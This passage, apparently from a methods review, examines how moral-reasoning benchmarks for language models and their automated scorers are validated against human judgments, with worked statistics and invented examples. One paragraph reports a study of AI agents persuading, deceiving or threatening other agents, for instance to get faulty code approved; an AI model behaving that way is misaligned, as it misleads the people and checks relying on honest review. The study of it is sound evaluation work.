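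The same doubt applies to some of the results in MORABLES. When models chose wrongly, they most often picked the moral based on the opening of the story. These choices make up 6.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, or nearly half of its mistakes. Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on the beginning of a narrative. That may be right, but a moral written from the opening can sometimes suit the whole story. If each of the 152 faulty fables had originally contained one distractor as good as the official moral, a perfect reader choosing between the two at random would have scored about 89%. A researcher who classified that reader's mistakes would have wrongly found a pattern of misjudgment.

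In another test, models had to label each option as a true or false moral of the story. The reported figures imply that GPT-4o accepted about 21% of the distractors. Accepting them was a mistake only if people would reject them when answering the same true-or-false question. Even the best models gave contradictory answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on the format of the question. This is stronger evidence of a weakness in the models because it does not assume that the answer key is correct.

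Researchers should therefore check the benchmark for errors before they conclude that the model is wrong. They can give new participants the items that models most often get wrong, without the answer key, and see whether they make the same choices as the models. As when coding disagreements, researchers should include some items that models get right, or they will correct only the errors that lower models' scores.

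## Checking the automated scorer against people

A benchmark with clear cases and a fair rubric can still produce wrong scores if models answer in prose, because a person or a program has to decide which criteria each answer meets. MoReBench's 500 public scenarios alone require more than 11,000 such decisions per model. That is too many for people to make, so the benchmark uses a language model as its scorer.

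Suppose the invented benchmark asks for written advice, and one criterion for Dana's case is that the answer recognizes the deception. A model writes that Dana "covered for a friend, which the manager might not appreciate". A lenient scorer would count this as recognizing the deception, but a strict one would not. A scorer may also give higher scores to answers that are long, sound confident or were written by the scorer itself. Checking the cases and the rubric would not reveal these problems.

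### Designing the check

To check a scorer, researchers compare its decisions with people's decisions about the same answers:

1. They sample answers from every model, every type of case and every score level. If nearly all the sampled answers are good, the sample says little about whether the scorer notices failures.
2. Two or more people grade each answer without seeing the scorer's decision, the model's name or each other's grades.
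3. The researchers compare the scorer with each person, and the people with one another, using the same measure. A scorer that agrees with people 80% of the time is poor if people agree with each other 95% of the time, but acceptable if they agree 80% of the time.
4. They count missed criteria and false alarms separately for each model.
5. Before grading starts, they set aside part of the sample as a final test set. They can revise the scorer's instructions as often as they like using the rest, but they use the test set only once.

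Without the fifth step, researchers could keep revising the instructions until the scorer matched people on 100 particular answers, but it would probably be less accurate on new answers.

### The accuracy of MoReBench's scorer

Chiu and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 76.29% for their scorer, GPT-oss-120b. F1 measures how well the scorer's decisions match a person's. For the decision "met", it is twice the number of criteria that both marked as met, divided by the number the person marked as met plus the number the scorer marked as met. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a scorer can't do well just by giving the more common answer.

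In an invented example, a person marks 60 criteria as met and 40 as not met. The scorer agrees on 51 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, so it marks 61 as met and 39 as not met. F1 is 2 × 51/(60 + 61) = 84% for "met" and 2 × 30/(40 + 39) = 76% for "not met". These average to a macro-F1 of 80%.

To check *MoReBench*'s automated scorer, two experts independently graded three models' answers to 100 scenarios, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Chiu and colleagues randomly chose one of the two experts' labels as the reference for 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria. They then calculated the scorer's macro-F1 for each of the three models and each of the AI's two roles, adviser and agent, and reported the lowest of the five results, 76.29%. This guards against a scorer that does well overall but badly on one model. GPT-5, the best scorer they tested, reached 77.46% but cost about 80 times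 as much. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, gives the 76.29% in its January 2026 summary without explaining how it was obtained.

If both experts marked criteria as met equally often, their kappa of 0.75 implies a macro-F1 against each other of (1 + 0.75)/2, or 87.5%. The scorer's 76.29% is therefore about 11 points worse than a second expert's score, although this comparison is slightly unfair because the scorer's figure comes from its worst category. Where the experts disagreed, the label was chosen at random, so even a perfect scorer would match it only half the time, which would lower its score by about six points. That leaves most of the scorer's shortfall from 100% unexplained, unless the experts often made the same mistakes.

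The check also covered only three of the 14 models in the main results. It included no answers from Gemini or Qwen models, or from GPT-oss-120b, which scored its own output. The main results are for the models' intermediate reasoning, but the paper describes the texts in the check only as responses. The scorer's error rates may differ between intermediate reasoning and responses.

A scorer that does well on one task may fail on another. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, also used GPT-oss-120b, this time to divide 100 points among five ethical theories for each step of a model's reasoning and to judge whether each switch from one theory to another was justified. Three people checked 30 items per task. Their point allocations had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the scorer's, where 1 means identical proportions. That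 is only slightly above 0.82, the similarity between the paper's own example of an allocation (40, 30, 20, 10 and 0) and an even split of 20 points per theory, which a scorer could give without reading anything.

On the second task, people considered 94.4% of the switches justified, while the scorer's average rating was only about 0.19 out of 1. Even that average is inflated, because reasoning with no switches automatically received a 1. About 17% of the cases kept the same main theory throughout, and if those are the cases that received a 1, the scorer gave the actual switches an average of about 0.02. Huang and colleagues suggest that most switches lack explicit justification, but their annotators' answers point to a problem with the scorer.

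### A frozen test set in practice

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of using a preset threshold and an untouched test set. The researchers collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 mental health cases. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, listed every treatment or resource in each answer and labeled it as recommended, neutral, advised against or mixed. The study is not about morality, but its scorer's task is similar to scoring moral reasoning because both require interpreting free text.

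Eight members of the study team graded 300 answers, with two people per answer. They used 100 answers for development and kept 200 for the final test. The main question was whether an answer advised against a treatment. The plan required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 between people to continue without revisions, or at least 0.67 to continue with them. The first round reached 0.771, so Flathers and colleagues made three changes to the coding guide and dated them before anyone used the test set:

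- Medical tests that an answer tells the person to get need a label, like any treatment.
- A treatment that an answer presents as a real option for later counts as recommended. If the answer gives reasons against it for this person, it counts as advised against, and if the answer only describes it, it counts as neutral.
- "Advises consulting a professional" includes professionals who are already treating the person.

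The table shows alpha on the 200 test answers.

| Question | Person with person | Scorer with person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer advise against the treatment? | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Which of the four labels applies? | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Does the answer advise consulting a professional? | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Does the answer say that it does not come from a doctor? | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Flathers and colleagues had decided to accept the scorer if it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and on the main question it did. A numerical margin would have been better, since "about as well" is open to interpretation. Agreement rose from 0.771 to 0.84 with the new guide, but the guide may not have caused the rise, because the two rounds used different answers. Flathers and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the first round to confusion between "recommended" and "neutral", but the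 main question counts both as not advised against, so this confusion could not have lowered that question's alpha.

The scorer's remaining errors were mostly in one direction. When both people chose the same label, the scorer matched it 95.5% of the time, but a program that always printed "recommended" would have matched 87%. Of the 293 labels that both people gave as "advised against", the scorer matched 86.3% and missed 40. It made about 40 errors in total on the main question for treatments that both people labeled the same way, so it almost never chose "advised against" when both people had chosen another label. The study's estimate that 8.8% of treatments were advised against is therefore probably too low.

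Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that the graders were study authors and saw the scorer's list of treatments highlighted in the text, though not its labels. Confirming a highlighted treatment took two clicks, while adding a missed one required searching for it and copying it. The reported 98% detection rate for treatments is therefore probably too high.

### When people agree more with the scorer than with each other

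In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents can persuade, deceive or threaten other agents, for example to get faulty code approved. They used language models to score the conversations and paid 247 annotators to check 300 of them. Annotators answered up to four yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether an agent had made a threat, and agreed with the scorer on 75% of answers. Two people rated 53 of the conversations and agreed with each other on only 68% of answers.

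The scorer may have been more accurate than the average annotator. If everyone's errors are independent, the agreement rates fit annotators who are right 80% of the time and a scorer that is right 92% of the time. Two annotators would then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and an annotator and the scorer would agree 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.08 ≈ 75% of the time.

But this calculation can't distinguish the right answer from a common mistake. If most people mistake forceful language for a threat and the scorer does too, the 92% shows only how consistently the scorer makes that mistake. The 68% is based on only 198 answers, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 61% to 74%.

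When two annotators agreed with each other, they also agreed with the scorer 91% of the time. The rate was 94% on questions that showed annotators the scorer's decision and asked whether it was correct, and 84% on yes-or-no questions, which annotators answered before seeing any decisions. The 84% figure is better evidence because people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown.

Smith and colleagues then read 48 of the disagreements, starting with those in which both annotators rejected the scorer's decision. Twelve were clear scorer errors. In half of these, the scorer marked an agent as refusing its instructions when the agent had only declined another agent's request or said what it had no authority to do. Almost all of the other 36 disagreements resulted from ambiguous rubrics. When judging whether an agent had offered to change its proposal, for example, the scorer counted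 offers made at any point in the conversation, but annotators counted only those made before the other agent rejected the proposal. Clarifying the question might resolve this disagreement, which would persist even with a better scorer.

### Correcting scores for known errors

If researchers know how often a scorer makes each kind of error, they can estimate what the scores would have been without them. Suppose that the scorer detects 85% of the criteria that an answer meets and correctly rejects 75% of those it does not meet. It then wrongly accepts 25% of unmet criteria. The observed share of met criteria includes correct detections and false alarms:

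observed share = 0.85 × true share + 0.25 × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25)

An observed 60% becomes 0.35/0.60, or about 58%, and an observed 70% becomes 0.45/0.60, or 75%. The real difference between the two models is almost 17 points, although the scorer showed only ten.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If researchers estimated them from 200 met and 200 unmet criteria, uncertainty in the rates alone would give the 75% a margin of error of about seven points either way. The error rates must also apply to the model being scored. In the next example, model B writes so fluently that the scorer correctly marks as unmet only 45% of the criteria the model fails to meet.

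| | Met criteria detected | Unmet criteria rejected | Observed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 75% | 60% | 58% |
| Model B | 85% | 45% | 70% | 50% |

Model B appears to lead by ten points but is really about eight points behind. The observed ranking would be correct if the scorer had the same error rates for both models and was more likely to credit a met criterion than an unmet one. Researchers therefore need to estimate error rates separately for each model, or at least for each family of similar models.

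Comparing macro-F1 between models can miss a scorer's bias toward one of them. Suppose two models each meet half of their criteria. For the first model, the scorer detects 85% of met criteria and rejects 75% of unmet ones. For the second, it detects 75% of met criteria and rejects 85% of unmet ones. Macro-F1 is about 80% for both, but the first model's observed score is 55% and the second's is 45%. Reporting the lowest macro-F1, as MoReBench does, would not reveal this bias.

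### Combining a few human grades with many automated ones

Another method estimates the scorer's average error without separating its two types. The scorer grades everything, and people grade a random sample. Researchers then calculate the average human grade minus the average automated grade on that sample and add the difference to the overall automated score. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general form of this method called prediction-powered inference.

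For example, the scorer marks 70% of 10,000 decisions as met. People check a random 400 of the 10,000 and mark 62% as met, where the scorer marked 69%. Subtracting this 7-point difference from the scorer's 70% gives a corrected score of 63%.

If people and the scorer disagree on 15% of the sampled decisions, the margin of error is about 3.8 points. With the 400 human grades alone, it would be 4.8 points. Adding the automated grades therefore improves precision about as much as adding 200 human grades would. A less accurate scorer would help less, and a very bad one could make the estimate less precise than one based on the human grades alone.

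The method assumes that the sample is random, that people graded it blind, and that human grades are the right standard. It does not require the scorer to be accurate or to make the same errors on every model. Researchers who choose difficult answers on purpose, as Flathers and colleagues did, must weight them to match the full set. They also need to allow for dependence among the roughly 23 decisions that come from each answer. Comparing models requires a human-graded sample of answers from each.

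### The alternative annotator test

Researchers may also want to know whether an automated scorer can replace human graders altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the scorer agree with the remaining annotators. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

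Suppose Ana marks a criterion as not met, while Ben, Chloe and the scorer mark it as met. When the test leaves out Ana, the scorer matches both remaining annotators and she matches neither, so the scorer wins. When it leaves out Ben, he and the scorer each match only Chloe, so they tie. For each annotator, the test calculates the share of items on which the scorer does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the scorer. The scorer beats an annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators, after correcting for the multiple comparisons.

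The test includes this allowance because people cost more than a scorer. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A scorer can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the test is most lenient when those people are experts. Saving money may justify this in some studies, but researchers who publish a moral benchmark should also report the result without the allowance.

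At least one of six models, all since superseded, passed on nine of ten datasets. None of the datasets contained moral dilemmas. The closest was about emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers, on which every model failed on four of ten aspects, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

The invented benchmark could not easily use this test because its 400 annotators judge different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by repeatedly drawing a few human grades for each item, replacing one with the scorer's, and measuring how much agreement changes. By default, the scorer passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. With the standard prompt, scorers passed in 71 of 201 combinations of scorer and dataset (35%). They passed in 95 when Omar and colleagues used the best prompt for each combination,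 but choosing the best of several results tends to make scorers look better than they are.

### Where the majority is the wrong reference

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, a scorer that always gives the majority's answer achieves the best possible result on their measure. Such a measure suits questions with one correct answer, but not moral disagreements.

Suppose a criterion requires the answer to give enough weight to Dana's loyalty, and it divides two groups as sharply as Priya's case did. 90% of group A say an answer meets the criterion, but only 10% of group B do. If group A makes up 60% of the annotators, 58% overall say "met". If many items divide people this way, a scorer that always matches the majority verdict will get a perfect score, even though it disagrees with nine out of ten members of group B on those items.

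Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that scorers are less likely to pass when annotators disagree a lot, and offer a modified test that takes minority opinions into account. Omar and colleagues warn that a scorer can pass their test without matching a smaller group's views, and suggest testing each group separately. They also recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, but alpha can be close to 0 on contested dilemmas even when opinion is stable.

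Benchmark authors can avoid some of this difficulty by scoring what an answer says separately from how good it is. People with opposite views of Dana's lie can still agree on whether an answer mentions that the manager was deceived, so a majority of careful readers is a reasonable reference for that criterion. Whether the answer gives loyalty enough weight is a moral question, so for that criterion benchmark authors should compare the scorer with the distribution of human grades, both overall and within each group. They should include the criterion in a single total score only if they are prepared to defend one answer to that question.

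## Why human validation is often missing, and what is used instead

Many benchmarks are published without the human checks described so far. Nobody seems to have counted how many moral benchmarks have passed a human check. Five recent reviews come close, but each counted something different, so their percentages cannot be combined into one figure.

### How often people check a benchmark

The largest review, by Bean and colleagues, covers language model benchmarks of every kind. Of the 445 papers it examined, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, which shows how well people do on a test but not whether its answer key is right. The review counted 53.4% as having some evidence of validity, but this includes papers whose authors only argued that their design captured what users want. Both figures are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average chance-corrected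 agreement was 0.524, which on a yes-or-no question would mean agreeing about 76% of the time.

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. In 52, researchers compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' or experts' judgments. In 28, they tested consistency, and in ten, they asked whether verdicts were reasonable even if they differed from the reference. Researchers therefore often use human judgments as answer keys, but Snoswell and colleagues did not count how many of those keys anyone had checked.

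The review that comes closest to counting how often researchers validate model output is about social science. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) covers 27 papers in eight leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts, for example by labeling headlines. Researchers compared the model's output with human data in 30 of the papers' 50 measurement tasks and reported no validation in eight. Some comparisons were very small, such as one that used 50 of 68,000 posts. If a model matched people on 40 of 50 posts, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

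Clausen and colleagues name five moral datasets in which crowdworkers checked and corrected material that a language model had written or altered. Their main finding is that the "vast majority" of their 45 datasets trace back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, which were all built mostly from Reddit posts and crowdsourced answers. But their own table lists only 27 related datasets, including those three, which is 60% of the total.

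When one benchmark reuses another's questions, it can inherit their faults. The general knowledge test MMLU took its moral questions, which are about moral standards in the US in 2020, from ETHICS. OpenAI published translations of MMLU, and a later benchmark, Global-MMLU, used them for ten of its 14 human-translated languages. Models answering in those languages still lose points for departing from American standards.

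*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 earlier instruments for measuring models' values and four collections of test items. The comparison is mainly about reliability, but its table also records many human checks. The next table combines some of these with the checks on GYROval itself and on MORPH-1K, the benchmark from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*.

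| Instrument | What people did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Value Portrait, 520 pairs of queries and replies | 681 people rated how closely replies matched their own thinking, about 46 per pair, and filled in a values questionnaire | Whether the links between ratings and values also hold for models |
| MoralChoice, 1,367 scenarios | Three annotators judged each scenario and were unanimous on 90% of the clear-cut ones | Whether a wider population would agree |
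| AIRiskDilemmas, 3,000 dilemmas | Two annotators checked the value labels on 150 dilemmas | How people would answer the dilemmas |
| DailyDilemmas, 1,360 dilemmas | The authors judged 90 dilemmas linked to 30 forum posts | Whether outsiders would agree |
| MORPH-1K, 1,000 vignettes | Two experts checked the details added to 30 vignettes | Whether the other additions are harmless |
| GYROval, 224 scenarios | Three experts approved 91 items, which served as models for the rest | How people would answer the scenarios |

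"Some human validation" can thus range from 681 respondents to the authors' own reading of 90 items. Didenko and colleagues list the missing human baseline as a limitation and say that GYROval measures how models rank against each other, not how they compare with a population.

### Documented and inferred reasons

In their papers, researchers give some reasons for omitting human validation. Other explanations fit the evidence, but none of these reviews or benchmark papers confirms them.

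| Reason | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and slowness | Documented | *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* gives both as reasons to avoid human baselines |
| Fast model turnover | Documented | The same paper argues that human evaluation cannot keep pace with new models |
| Doubts about online answers | Documented | The same paper cites evidence that chatbots write many of them |
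| No agreed standard of correctness | Documented | Snoswell and colleagues and Libert and colleagues both reject a human ground truth on this basis |
| Low priority | Partly documented | Desai and colleagues suggest it as an explanation |
| Reuse of older labels | Partly documented | The reuse is well recorded, but its effect on new checks is an inference |
| Difficult recruitment | Inferred | Studies that did recruit people often missed their targets |
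| Ethics review | Inferred | Studies without human participants can usually skip it |
| Publication incentives | Inferred | Leading conferences accept papers without evidence of validity |

Model turnover is a weaker reason to skip human validation than it seems. A new model release does not change what most Canadian adults think of Dana's lie, so a validated answer key can serve for years. Only the check on an automated scorer has to be repeated for new models. The items may eventually leak into training data, a real problem for the 66 of 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey that used fixed test cases. But replacing leaked items takes much less work than collecting new human judgments for every model.

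Reusing data from an earlier benchmark can give the impression that someone else has already checked it. In Bean and colleagues' review, 42.6% of the benchmarks took at least some of their data from earlier ones. Reuse also makes validation more useful, because a proper human study of ETHICS would provide some evidence about every dataset that copied its items.

The evidence that human validation is a low priority comes from a study that used a language model to label headlines for four concepts. The researchers validated only the labels for the concept most central to their paper, so they evidently knew how to do it. Didenko and colleagues note that they recruited nobody and needed no institutional ethics approval. Leaving people out therefore saves a step, but they don't say that this influenced their decision, and they describe the lack of a human sample as a scientific weakness.

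The evidence that publication incentives help explain the missing validation is also indirect, and it doesn't show any particular researchers' motives. About 207 of the 445 papers in Bean and colleagues' review presented no evidence of validity, but leading conferences still published them, so reviewers evidently did not insist on it. The number of papers on moral competence also doubled about every 14 months in Snoswell and colleagues' sample, and such fast growth may reward researchers for publishing a benchmark before somebody else does.

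### What a check costs

The registered plan for the invented benchmark requires 20 people to judge each of 200 dilemmas. At two minutes per judgment, that is 8,000 minutes, or 133 hours. At £12.71 an hour, the UK's minimum wage for adults since April 2026, the annotators' pay comes to about £1,700 before recruitment fees. If they also retell each case and explain their verdict, and each judgment takes five minutes as a result, their pay comes to about £4,200.

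According to Didenko and colleagues' table, MoralChoice paid about 100 annotators $15 an hour, for a total of $4,600. These are ordinary sums for a research project.

Rubrics take longer to check. If five annotators spent 30 seconds on each of MoReBench's 23,018 criteria, they would need about 959 hours in total. That would cost £12,200 at the minimum wage, or around £38,000 for philosophers who charge £40 an hour. But a random sample of 1,000 criteria would be enough to estimate the share of defective ones to within about three percentage points, which is far narrower than the range of estimates that Zhu and Lazar got from language models. Checking the sample would take five philosophers 42 hours in total and cost less than £1,700.

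Wages are only part of the cost. Someone also has to design the study, apply for ethics approval, translate the items and analyze the results, and a month of a researcher's time can easily cost more than paying all 400 annotators. The cost also depends heavily on the population studied. Repeating the hypothetical study in 20 countries would cost about £34,000 in wages at the same rate, before any translation.

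Cost is therefore a poor excuse for skipping human validation of a short benchmark that makes a claim about one country, though it is a better excuse when a benchmark makes a claim about all of humanity.

### Stability under irrelevant changes

Some researchers avoid human answers on principle, and the most common replacement is to test whether a model's answers are stable. MORPH-1K is based on the idea that a model that recognizes what matters morally in a case should still recognize it after someone adds irrelevant material. The researchers only compare the model's answers with each other, so nobody has to decide which answer is correct.

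A language model wrote the 1,000 vignettes. The researchers then added three kinds of noise: short emotional stories, irrelevant details within the case, and unrelated chat histories. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each version. For each feature in one list, a program used text embeddings to find the closest match in the same model's other list, then averaged the similarities. For comparison, the researchers calculated how similar a model's answers were for two unrelated vignettes, which gave a floor between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model.

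All eight models stayed well above their floors, with average similarities between 0.80 and 0.86. The noise often changed how many features the models listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, came close to the floor or fell below it in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

The floor is a lenient standard, because it only requires two answers about the same case to be more alike than answers about different cases. An average can also hide the loss of one crucial feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Dana's case, one of which is that Dana deceived the manager. If the other nine reappear exactly after noise is added, but the closest match to the deception has a similarity of only 0.6, the average is still (9 × 1 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96.

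The paper acknowledges that stability is necessary but not sufficient, since a model could give the same generic list every time. The method also depends on people. Its assumption that models do well on clean cases comes from earlier human studies, and the noise it adds must be morally irrelevant. The two experts agreed almost completely that the additions to 30 vignettes were irrelevant. Even if they had found no problems in those 30, up to about 10% of all the altered vignettes could still contain a morally relevant change.

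Libert and colleagues use stability in a broader test with four conditions. A model's decisions should stay the same when only the wording changes, move in one direction as the stakes rise, not resemble coin flips, and never favor an option that everyone involved considers worse. In their sales scenario, the upgrade offered to the confused elderly customer ranges from a trivial fee to half of a monthly pension. A model could always recommend the upgrade, whatever its price, and still get full marks if it followed the clear instructions in the versions where everyone agrees. Libert and colleagues accept this because they claim only to test for a minimum standard.

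### Consistency as a training target

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that making a model more consistent did not usually improve its moral judgment, which suggests that consistency is not a good sign of such judgment. They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory and then judged them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Training rewarded the arguments that won.

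The researchers then tested the model on other benchmarks. The third column of the table shows the results when they replaced the training with four carefully chosen examples in the prompt.

| Measure | Original model | After training | With four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
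| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

The trained model became more than twice as stable under reordering, but it sided with the narrator about as often as before and did slightly worse on fables. The four examples produced the most stable model, but it also accepted the user's framing most readily. A researcher who measured only the first row would have ranked the three versions in exactly the wrong order for resisting misleading questions.

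The fable result is the weakest of these because it depends on the repaired answer key of MORABLES, which has no human score for comparison. In the second row, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat siding with both narrators as a failure of validity, but it is a type of inconsistency, because the model contradicts itself. Their experiment therefore partly shows that one kind of consistency can improve without another. They also trained only one small model, once per setup, although two variants of the training gave the same overall pattern.

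Other evidence also suggests that consistency in one setting is weak evidence about results in another. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which models' answers to a values questionnaire had a median correlation of only 0.04 with the values in their free-text responses. In GYROval, model rankings were more consistent across roles than chance would predict, but on one of its two scales, the average correlation between the rankings from any two roles was just 0.35.

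Didenko and colleagues also altered the internal activity associated with a value in five models. This could reverse between 50% and 100% of a model's choices, which they consider strong support for the benchmark's validity. The result shows that the choices depend on that activity. But the researchers left 40 control items out of this analysis, so they can't tell whether the activity represents a cultural value or a feature that happens to accompany it in their scenarios.

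### Language models in place of annotators

A more direct substitute is to simulate the annotators with a language model. Researchers might prompt it to answer as a retired teacher from Quebec, then as a young father from Alberta, and so on, collecting 400 sets of answers in an afternoon. Two of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed simulated survey participants this way.

Clausen and colleagues object that using models' output to evaluate models is circular. They consider it more acceptable when a benchmark applies a clearly defined moral principle than when it claims to describe what people think. Most of the datasets in their survey make that second claim.

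The circularity can distort the scores badly. Suppose a simulated panel gets the human majority's view right on 170 of the 200 invented dilemmas and wrong on 30. Two models, C and D, each disagree with the human majority on 36 dilemmas, so both should score 82%. Model C comes from the same company as the simulator and shares 24 of the panel's errors. Model D shares only five, about as many as would be expected by chance.

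| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the human majority | 164 (82%) | 164 (82%) |
| Errors shared with the simulator | 24 | 5 |
| Agrees with the simulated key | 182 (91%) | 144 (72%) |

Model C gains nine points for resembling the simulator and Model D loses ten, although both predict people's views equally well. Shared errors are a realistic worry, since Machidon and colleagues found that leading models' moral reasons resembled one another far more than people's did.

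Simulated annotators are especially unreliable on contested cases, because models tend to give one answer where people disagree, as Taubenfeld and colleagues found. Moderate success at imitating human ratings in one study, as with Xu and colleagues' demographic role-play, doesn't establish that the method works for other populations or kinds of questions.

Simulation can still help before a human study, for example to find confusing wording or test the analysis code. Researchers can also use a random sample of human judgments to correct the simulated results, as with automated scorers, but this requires some human participants.

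### Review by the authors

Authors often read their own items and remove the bad ones. This is quick and catches typos, impossible facts and duplicated cases. DailyDilemmas reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.526 on 90 dilemmas judged by its authors, which is well short of perfect agreement even though they knew what the dataset was for.

Authors know which conflict they had in mind when they wrote a case, so they rarely notice that it can be read another way. They also have an interest in the result. And if they all work in the same field, their agreement is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

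Expert review is much more useful when the question requires expertise. Paid crowdworkers in North America and Britain wrote examples of justice, duty, virtue and utilitarian comparison for ETHICS. Clausen and colleagues argue that some of these examples are actually about personal preference, etiquette or common sense, and they advise against leaving such work to crowdworkers. Two philosophers could judge better than 20 untrained people whether an item tests its intended theory, but they should not be the people who wrote the item.

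### The case against human judgment as a standard

Snoswell and colleagues argue that the usual comparison with human verdicts is wrong in principle, and that recruiting a more representative group would not fix it. Reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so researchers have to combine their answers. Different methods of doing this give different results, and the combined view can be inconsistent even when each person's views are consistent.

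In Dana's case, for example, three judges agree that Dana acted wrongly if the lie did harm and loyalty does not excuse a harmful lie, but they disagree about whether those two conditions hold.

| | The lie did harm | Loyalty is no excuse for a harmful lie | Dana acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

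The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would score 100%, even though its answers would be inconsistent.

Snoswell and colleagues would therefore hold a model to the same standard as people in a society with many moral views. Its verdicts should stay within an acceptable range and be based on adequate reasons, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable.

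These arguments don't apply to descriptive benchmarks, because those benchmarks measure people's judgments. Clausen and colleagues suggest reporting "agreement" instead of "accuracy" for them, so that nobody mistakes a popular judgment for a correct one.

For normative benchmarks, the objection is strong against using a majority vote as the correct answer to a contested case, but much weaker against human validation as a whole. Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases, where almost everyone can see which answer is unreasonable. Their criteria also need human judges, because someone has to decide which verdicts fall within the acceptable range and which reasons are adequate. Researchers have hardly developed this alternative yet. Snoswell and colleagues call work on the acceptable range "still untouched", although their survey counted ten papers that assess whether verdicts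 are reasonable.

Another version of the objection is that a future model might reason better than people, and a human standard would then mark its insights as errors. This could happen, so a model's arguments are worth examining when it disagrees with the answer key. But a claim to superior insight needs its own evidence, because otherwise benchmark developers could describe any wrong answer as moral progress. For example, informed critics might find no fault in the model's argument, or might discover a fact that the original judges overlooked.

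Giving up human verdicts as moral truth changes what researchers should ask people to check, but it does not remove the need for people.

### What an unvalidated benchmark can support

A benchmark without human validation can still produce useful findings, as long as they are about the model's behavior on that benchmark.

| Claim | Supported without validation? |
|---|---|
| The model gave the answer in the key on 164 of 200 items | Yes |
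| The new version answered 31 items differently from the old one | Yes, if the test conditions were the same and repeated runs rarely differ that much |
| The model changed its verdict when the options swapped places | Yes |
| Irrelevant details changed the model's verdict | Only if readers can see the details and agree that they are irrelevant |
| The model ranked above another on this set of items | Yes, with the margin of error |
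| The model agrees with most people | No |
| The model reasons well about ethics | No |
| The model is fit to give moral advice | No |

An unvalidated benchmark can also reveal a failure so plain that readers can judge it themselves. If a model recommends an upgrade that costs an elderly customer half of their pension, researchers can print the case and the answer in full. One such example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in other cases.

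Authors should state the benchmark's status in words that say who checked what. "Validated by humans" is too vague, and "preliminary" tells readers almost nothing. Before its gate, the invented benchmark could carry this notice:

> Ten people supplied the answer key, and no independent group has checked the items or the key. Scores measure only agreement with this key, so they are not evidence of agreement with the public or of good moral reasoning.

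After the failed gate, the authors would have to replace it:

In a preregistered study, 171 of the benchmark's 200 answer keys matched the majority view in a new sample of adults in Canada, short of the 180 required to pass. The authors are revising the benchmark and do not claim that its scores show agreement with most Canadian adults.

If judges have checked only part of the benchmark, the notice should give the number of items checked, the number of judges and any connection the judges have to the authors. For MORPH-1K, it could state that two experts reviewed the added details in 30 of the 1,000 vignettes, and that no one has compared the models' lists of features with people's lists for the same cases.

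The notice should appear next to the score, including in the abstract and on any public ranking of models. People who copy a score of 82% into a slide or press release will seldom check the paper for its limitations.
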